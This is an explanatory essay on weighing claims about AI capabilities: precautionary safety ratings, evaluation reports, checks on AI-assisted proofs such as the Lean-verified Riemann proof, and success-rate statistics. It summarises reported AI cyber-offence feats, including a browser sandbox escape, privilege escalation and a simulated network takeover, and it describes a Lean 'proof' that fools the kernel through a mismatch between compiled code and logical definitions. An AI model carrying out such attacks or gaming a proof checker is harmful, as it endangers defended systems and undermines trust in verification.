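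OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for users. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a system can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" of this ability and describes the rating as precautionary. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a public post that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The following month, OpenAI used almost the same wording as the system card for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

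"No definitive evidence" could describe a probability of 10 percent or 90 percent, and OpenAI gave no figure, either with that phrase or in its written rule. In its framework, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, even before a formal decision. Taken literally, "likely" means more than 50 percent. That seems far too high when the company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so its precautionary ratings make more sense than its rule.

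### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show what happens as evidence accumulates. "Critical" is the framework's top level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

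On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It cited preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but published no scores. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had the ability, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all its agentic uses.

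On 1 September OpenAI said that it now believed Astra met the threshold. The definition was the same on both dates, so only the evidence had changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three main pieces of it:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
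- In assessments led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI doesn't date the individual tests, so some of this evidence may have existed by 7 August. But the new benchmark covers June to August, so at least its final version probably came later.

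This evidence makes the ability much more probable, but it doesn't quite meet the definition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't report how much the experts helped, how many attempts Astra needed or how often it failed. The definition also requires success "without human intervention", while OpenAI says in its summary only that Astra worked "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of them. The evidence is more than enough for a safety team to impose safeguards, but not enough for a journalist to write that Astra can break into most well-defended systems by itself.

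The April 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August 2026 that a rewrite was under way, but the post of 1 September still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. If "cannot rule out" carried the same duties as a designation, work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August unless the missing standard already existed. OpenAI could argue that its stricter controls were that standard, but it doesn't mention the halt rule in either announcement.

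Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, a rare figure for the cost of precaution. That is a large expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but it seems unlikely to outweigh even a modest chance of leaving a model with these abilities unguarded.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

The rules discussed so far are ones companies wrote for themselves. Advocates of a broader approach want governments to make developers prove their systems are safe, by submitting evidence for a public body to review. They argue that an outside evaluator may find nothing dangerous because of too little time, access or skill, and that a rule that presumes a system is safe until shown otherwise lets the company benefit from each of those shortcomings.

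Their usual model is medicine. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is harmful. Critics reply that drug regulators have often been too slow to approve good treatments. Some prefer aviation as a model, because its strict safety rules have a better reputation.

Aviation may be the more popular example because excessive caution there mostly costs money. But people can die when a medicine arrives late, and AI looks more like medicine in this respect. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. A regulator that counted only the dangers of release would set both C1 and its threshold too low.

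The comparison with medicine is also imperfect because a drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, while a model can do more when someone builds it a better harness. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. OpenAI likewise treats any one round of elicitation as only a lower bound. Developers increasingly present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to Barnett and Thiergart, such arguments often assume that a model can't do harm with an ability it failed to show in tests, and that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes them responsible for defending those assumptions, which could still be false.

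The rule would amount to a ban if it required developers to show safety with near certainty. It could instead require them to show that serious, well-funded attempts to elicit the ability failed and that the safeguards withstood attack, which is expensive but possible. Opponents who call the rule a ban because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe confuse the burden of proof with the evidence threshold. Advocates invite this objection when they speak of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", because they set the threshold as high as a criminal court does.

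Opponents also worry that a strict rule would slow careful companies while careless ones went ahead. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Common rules would deal with the problem more directly. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as advocates want, although the level of evidence remains to be settled.

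Regulation has moved partway in this direction. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists loss of human control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law.

Requiring someone to assess a risk doesn't settle how good the evidence must be. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control and rated the case only "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious flaws. They stress that this rating is not a probability. They add that a realistic experiment on the most dangerous abilities may be too risky to run, so regulators shouldn't demand equally strong evidence for every kind of risk.

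That conclusion is right if it means that the absence of realistic experiments shouldn't count against a danger that nobody can safely test, but the difficulty of testing isn't evidence for the danger either. The harm that could result from missing the danger justifies a lower threshold. Uuk and colleagues' main recommendation, to invest in better evidence through independent testing and incident reports, fits that reasoning well.

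### What companies' evaluation reports leave out

A developer that bears the burden of proof has to explain why its results support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain this. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was reaching its limit. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and did not explain why or say which results would have changed that conclusion.

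The reports from the other companies had similar gaps. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the protections it had given Opus 4, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable. As Stein-Perlman points out, a model less capable than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous.

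A test result should change the estimated probability that a model has an ability only if the result is more or less likely with the ability than without it. If the model would get the same score either way, a prior of 5 percent stays at 5 percent, however many questions the test contains. A company can help readers judge whether a result is informative by saying in advance which score would indicate danger.

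Stein-Perlman also accuses the companies of weak elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, while the same model had scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman says it should have explained why. In a more extreme case, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the flaws of one type in a Meta benchmark. Barnett and Thiergart report that a better harness raised this to 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

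In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, one reader asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is. Another defended high thresholds for declaring danger, because tests without long projects or continual learning provide little evidence about real usefulness. That defence has some force, but it also undermines the reports, because such tests would then provide little evidence of safety either.

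Stein-Perlman expected evaluation results to have little influence on what companies do. Astra is a good counterexample, since a few days of results led OpenAI to pause work on its most important model. His complaint about explanations has held up better. In September OpenAI did state the criterion and describe the evidence for it, but it was explaining why a model was dangerous, which takes less than explaining why one is safe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism, that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

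### When a precaution becomes a headline

People mistake precautionary ratings for findings. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), which covered the rating of ChatGPT agent, says in its first sentence that the model "might" raise the risk, but its headline omits "might". Barak, who works at OpenAI, also dropped the caution in a post quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, describing the agent as the first model the company had "classified" as High. OpenAI had officially said it would "treat" the launch as High, which leaves open whether the agent was High.

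People can then cite the label as evidence in later arguments. OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 "similarly to ChatGPT agent". A reader could mistake the two ratings for two demonstrations of the same ability, but in both cases OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence. A frightening rating can also advertise the product by suggesting that it is powerful. An investor or rival company that took the July rating as proof would be making the same mistake as the sales team in the worked example.

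The answer is not to stop issuing such ratings. The biosecurity organisation behind NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for rating the agent High without definitive evidence, and by the reasoning of the formula it was right to. A company that had to wait for proof would sometimes have to wait for an attack. But anyone who repeats a rating should say whether it records a finding or a precaution:

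| Developer's statement | What a report can say about the ability |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 has ASL-3 protections (May 2025) | Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. |
| ChatGPT agent is treated as High in biology (July 2025) | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. |
| Critical cyber capability "cannot" be ruled out for Astra (7 August 2026) | Early results were strong enough to worry OpenAI, which published no scores. |
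| Astra meets the Critical threshold (1 September 2026) | OpenAI believes that Astra has the ability and has published some of its evidence. |

Developers could put a probability next to the rating. For example, they could write, "We think there is a 20 percent chance that this model has this capability, and we are acting as if it does." This would be harder to turn into a false headline, and outsiders could check over several years whether about one in five such warnings turned out to be true.

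## Check a single success

An existence proof needs a verified success, but AI companies often announce a success before outsiders have had time to verify it. Before repeating such an announcement, readers can work through six questions. They should be taken in order, because who deserves credit for a result doesn't matter if the result is wrong.

| Question | How to find out | What a bad answer means |
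|---|---|---|
| Is the result correct? | Repeat the calculation, run a checker, or ask independent experts to look for errors | There is no success to explain |
| Is it the result claimed? | Compare the exact statement that someone verified with the one in the announcement | The success supports a different claim |
| Is it new? | Search the literature and ask specialists | The system may have found an existing answer |
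| Who did what? | Read the prompts, the logs and their dates | People did part of the work that the announcement credits to the system |
| How many attempts were there? | Ask for the failures and the total cost | The success is a poor guide to the next attempt |
| What follows about the system? | Word the claim as narrowly as the evidence requires | Readers expect an ability that nobody has shown |

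Mathematics is a good field for learning these checks because people can determine whether a result is correct with more certainty than in biology or software.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5. Several mathematicians have since verified it independently, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

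The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn the coordinates of one point into the coordinates of another. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a function is the factor by which it stretches a small region around a point, with a minus sign if it flips the region like a mirror. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never flattens or folds the space near any point. The conjecture, as SciTechDaily explains, is that another polynomial function can always undo a function of this kind.

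Alpöge's function F turns a point (x, y, z) into a point with these coordinates:

- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, F must have a constant non-zero determinant and send two different points to the same point, so that it has no inverse.

Checking the merger takes only fractions. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then:

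- F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

So F sends this point to (−1/4, 0, 0). It sends (0, 0, −1/4) to the same place, because when x and y are zero, F₁ equals z, and F₂ and F₃ are zero. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also goes there. It is the first point with the signs of x and y reversed, which leaves F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, both of which are zero.

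The determinant takes longer to check. Near the origin, F is approximately (z, y, 2x), which swaps two axes and doubles one direction, so the determinant there is −2. To show that it is −2 everywhere, we can compute the nine partial derivatives and write u for 1 + xy and w for x²z. The determinant then contains only u and w, and every term except −2 cancels. For example, the coefficient of w² is −18u³(u − 1) − 18u³ + 18u⁴, which is zero. A free algebra program can do the expansion in seconds.

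A reader who has done this doesn't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude about F, whereas the cost of the Bun port has to be taken on someone's word. Counterexamples are unusually easy to check, because a calculation is enough to expose a bad one. Errors in a proof can be harder to find. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two famous 20th-century mathematicians, both claimed to have proved the conjecture, and others had to find subtle errors in their arguments.

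On the second question, announcing that "AI settles the Jacobian conjecture" would claim too much. The version Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939, for any number of dimensions, is false. F is a counterexample in three dimensions, and anyone can extend it to more by adding coordinates that it leaves unchanged. But the original version from 1884, which covers only two dimensions, remains open.

### A proof too long to read

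On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had also found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. This function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

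Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are sound, any formal statement whose proof passes this check is true, but it may not mean what its title suggests. Suppose someone tried to formalize the Riemann hypothesis but accidentally restricted it to zeros with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a short proof of it. Someone therefore has to check separately that the formal statement matches the claim.

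The certification came a day after the proof, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is a joint statement by the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. The organisations that support the two, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed it. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof because it met four criteria:

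- *The statement is correct.* Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- *The code proves that statement.* Volunteers wrote a separate file that isolates Mathlib's version, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
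- *The proof is valid.* Several separately written checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published these criteria on his blog on 12 November, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports. So nobody could accuse the checkers of choosing a standard to suit the proof.

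*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so he could not have worded it to make his task easier. The project also used the surrounding theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would probably have exposed any serious mistake in the definitions. Critics have much more to check when a claimant writes both the statement and the proof.

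The certification covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a generalised version, which applies to a larger family of functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checks all five theorems in the code and explains why their wording matches both versions.

The kernel's approval can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short proof, accepted by Lean, of a theorem that had taken more than 350 years to prove. Lean's logical definition of one text-handling function gave an empty result where the compiled version gave the whole text. The proof used that mismatch to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. This worked only because the proof added an axiom that makes Lean accept the results of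 compiled code. A one-line command that lists a proof's axioms exposes the addition, and would also expose a *sorry*, the marker that lets an author skip a step. Rubinstein ran that command on Alpöge's theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

Bugs in the kernel itself are a more serious worry. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* describes one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of another famous conjecture. The remedy is to check a proof with several kernels. Programmers have written them in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Human review is hardly safer. Twelve referees spent four years checking a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and at the end they were 99 percent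 sure it was correct.

The case for Alpöge's proof has strengthened since the certification. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it the next day.

Human understanding of the proof lags far behind. Rubinstein's own guide to it was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete readable account and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. The lack of a prize isn't evidence of an error, because Clay's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least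 two years (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

A claim fails the first check for now if nobody outside the company making it can do the check. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved part of another Clay problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. It did not release the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct", and readers should wait for that too.

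### Does the checked statement match the claim?

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by an internal version of Astra. One was a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, with 37,000 lines of Lean code. A day later J. L. Nielsen published a paper arguing that the code did not refute the conjecture.

The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo. Mathematicians can build a structure called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if a group meets two conditions. The first, ICC, requires the group to be infinite and every element except the identity to have infinitely many *conjugates*. The conjugates of x are the elements gxg⁻¹, where g can be any element of the group. The second, property (T), is a technical form of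 rigidity. To refute the conjecture, OpenAI needed two different groups that meet both conditions and produce the same algebra.

Nielsen objected that one of OpenAI's two groups meets neither condition. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) describes how Nielsen traced the objects in the code back to their mathematical originals. He argued that the code's lemmas about ICC concern a transformed object rather than the group itself. He conceded that the code might correctly prove all its stated results, and that he had not independently verified whether the other group is ICC.

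梦晨 gives three possible explanations for such a mismatch:

- The code defines property (T) differently from mathematicians.
- A proof covers only part of a group, but the code applies it to the whole.
- The group in the code isn't the one in OpenAI's written explanation.

The conjecture could still be true only if a definition were faulty. The kernel is designed to catch the second mistake. The third wouldn't matter, because any pair of groups with the right properties refutes the conjecture, even if OpenAI's document describes a different pair. A critic could therefore check the final theorem and the definitions it relies on instead of all 37,000 lines.

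Nielsen wrote his objections in Lean too. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted his abstract, including the claim that "the conjecture remains open". But Nielsen's doubt about OpenAI's code also applies to his own. His code may correctly prove something about a different group from the one OpenAI used.

Two other counterexamples refute the conjecture, and Nielsen's argument about OpenAI's groups doesn't apply to either. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives one, found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools under Zhou's guidance. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives the other.

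It very probably fails against OpenAI's groups as well. Zhou describes them as ICC groups with property (T) and explains that they differ because only one contains elements that return to the identity after exactly four repetitions. Their algebras are still the same, because each depends on how a shared group moves the points of an associated space, and the two movements match. Zhou had a competing result and stood to gain from an error in OpenAI's, so his acceptance carries some weight. Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also treats OpenAI's construction as a disproof. Neither Zhou nor Weisstein replies to Nielsen line by line, so OpenAI's code could still contain a mistake, but that would no longer change the answer to Connes's question.

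On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of Clay's seven, with a proof in Lean and a written paper. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two proofs don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If he is right, the Lean check supports the claim that the problem is solved, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true is relying on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

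### New answers and old ones

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many conjectures, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found papers that already contained the solutions, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. "Open" on Bloom's website means that he doesn't know of a solution.

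The solutions Weil cited were correct but not new. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems. The two are easier to confuse when a problem is obscure. The Jacobian conjecture was so famous that specialists would almost certainly have known about an earlier counterexample.

Many results lie somewhere between retrieval and a wholly new idea. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues gave a shorter version of the argument that people could verify. They found that the argument relied crucially on ideas traceable, "at least in retrospect", to earlier mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results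 similarly combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

A theorem can be new even if its proof uses ideas from earlier papers, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work. But the use of known ideas limits what the theorem shows about the system. The evidence supports the strong claim that Astra proved a new theorem by combining known ideas. To claim that Astra invented a new method, a specialist would need to confirm that the method is new.

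### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's result is that they can "blow up", meaning the speed they predict becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents found an example of this under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress that he and Alpöge had made on related problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says they were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had used a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations, according to Scientific American.

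This matters for judging what the agents can do, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Finding a promising approach to a famous problem is often the hardest part of solving it. If OpenAI's staff gave the agents an approach that people had already developed, the agents showed that they could carry it through, which is considerably less than finding a proof from only the problem statement and the published literature.

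The order of the announcements doesn't settle which of these happened, since both teams had been working before they went public. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, because Alpöge works for OpenAI's main rival. The best evidence would be dated logs showing when OpenAI started on the problem, what its staff already knew, and what they told the agents. Until independent reviewers have seen such logs, a careful writer would credit the result to OpenAI's mathematicians and agents, mention the earlier human programme, and say that influence is disputed.

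For the Riemann hypothesis, the division of labour is clearer, but we know it largely from Alpöge's account. He says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, in a note that Mint (2026) quotes. This is a striking admission from a mathematician, but it is also what his employer would want investors to hear in the week of its stock market debut. Lean can confirm the theorem but not his account of how he and Claude found it.

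In biology, even the first question can remain open. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, but nobody yet knows what this system does. The evidence so far is a pattern, so a report should say only that "Claude identified a pattern that may belong to an unknown enzyme system." Who found it first is also in dispute. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the records of those exchanges matter as much as the laboratory work, because they could show whether Claude found the pattern independently.

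### Counting the attempts

A list of successes can leave out how many problems went unsolved and how much the solutions cost. On FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 problems, Astra solved 2 (about 3 percent) within the fixed budget. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved 5 (about 7 percent) at a cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution.

A company could publish only the five solutions, and every one might be correct, new and impressive, but readers wouldn't know that Astra had failed on the other 63 problems. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $3,000 on a favourite problem needs to know about those failures. Reporting 5 out of 68 without mentioning the extra spending would also mislead, since Astra solved only 2 within the fixed budget.

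A valid proof found on the thousandth try is as secure as one found on the first. In fields without a reliable checker, though, extra attempts can make the result itself doubtful. If a system tests 1,000 spurious patterns in biological data with a statistical test that has a 5 percent false positive rate, it will report about 50 discoveries, all of them false. To judge whether a pattern like the one in the enzyme case is real, a reader therefore needs to know how many patterns the search covered.

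After the unit distance result, the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out, in a comment reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, that the announcement doesn't show all the times when AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Those errors matter because somebody has to find them. An expert who reads twenty faulty proofs, all presented as correct, to find one good one has done a lot of the work. If a proof assistant's kernel rejects the faulty ones automatically, finding the good one mainly takes computing time.

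It isn't always obvious what counts as an attempt. OpenAI's 10,000 agents could be one attempt by a very large system or thousands of attempts by small ones, depending on how closely they worked together. Total cost is often a better measure because it includes failed branches, however they are counted. For the Jacobian counterexample, SciTechDaily noted that Anthropic had not published details of Alpöge's prompts or Claude's output. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Claude found F in an afternoon or after months of failed searches.

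### From the result to the system

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University who works on a project that tests AI on research mathematics, said the Jacobian counterexample did not change his view of AI at all. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, he argues that there are many polynomials, and that checking them is hard for people but easy for machines. A proof would have shown why something was true, whereas this counterexample showed only that the conjecture is false.

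Blumberg is right that the result is weak evidence of deep understanding. But his explanation is incomplete, because ordinary computers could also check polynomials quickly, and nobody had found a counterexample with them. The search space is enormous, so either Claude or Alpöge had to choose where to look, and the missing prompts would show which. The defensible claim is that Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

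The Riemann proof supports a much stronger claim about long arguments. In July, Fortune (2026) reported Buzzard's view that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. In November, Claude and Alpöge produced a far longer proof, but they used Lean, which rejects such nonsense. The success was therefore achieved by a system that included a proof checker and an expert, and it doesn't show that the same model would write a sound 150-page argument in ordinary prose.

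Success on one famous problem also doesn't show that AI will solve the next. In the comments on Computational Complexity, one reader contrasted Navier–Stokes with P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The reader argued that people had already found an approach to a Navier–Stokes blow-up that thousands of agents could explore, but that nobody has found a comparable approach to P versus NP. That could change quickly, and an AI system might find one. But the 2026 results are much better evidence that AI can complete a promising approach than that it can find one where people have none.

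## Measure how often it succeeds, and exclude false successes

A correct proof only has to be found once, but people want to use most abilities repeatedly, so they need to know how often a system succeeds. In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, counted how often Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it from start to finish, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

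AISI then received a later version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts with each version are too few to show that the model had become twice as good.

### What ten attempts can show

Users care about the underlying success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed in a very long series under the same conditions. The rate observed in ten attempts can be far from it by luck. A *confidence interval* gives the range of underlying rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Ten attempts would produce three or more successes only about one time in forty if the underlying rate were 7 percent, and three or fewer about as rarely if it were 65 percent.

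For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. It overlaps a lot with the first one, but that doesn't settle whether the two rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the rates directly by calculating how often a random division of the twenty attempts, nine of them successes, into two groups of ten would split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six. That would happen about 37 percent of the time (p = 0.37), so the difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, though the result is also weak evidence that the two versions are equally good. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between underlying rates of 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version.

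The improvement is more credible because the later version also completed AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it. Counting completed steps is also useful, because an agent that fails at step 30 has shown more capability than one that fails at step 2. The early Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

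### Why more runs may add little

Ten attempts at 32 steps shouldn't be counted as 320 separate tests, because an agent that gets stuck at step 15 never tries step 16. One weakness can therefore account for 18 missing steps. All ten attempts also took place on the same network, "The Last Ones", and even a hundred more there would provide little evidence of how the model would do on other networks.

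The same problem affects tests with many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose that a test contains 30 such tasks, that the agent runs each one six times, and that it succeeds half the time on the ones it solves only sometimes. Its overall success rate is 50 percent. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, the same as for 42 independent runs, because the sixth run of a task that the agent always solves adds almost no information. Treating all 180 runs as independent would give a margin of about 7 points. Running each task twelve times would leave the margin at about 15 points, while doubling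 the number of tasks would cut it to about 11.

AISI allows for this by resampling the results from its suite of smaller cyber tasks. It draws a random sample of the tasks, then a random sample of the runs on each, recalculates the result, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty from both sources. This method still treats the tasks as unrelated. If ten of them depend on the same trick, they provide much less evidence than ten unrelated tasks would.

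### At least once, or every time

Two measures with similar names describe what happens over several tries. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

A system that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), so a company can truthfully report a score of 65 percent for a system that usually fails. A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of succeeding in all ten attempts (pass^10), so it will probably fail at least one of ten jobs.

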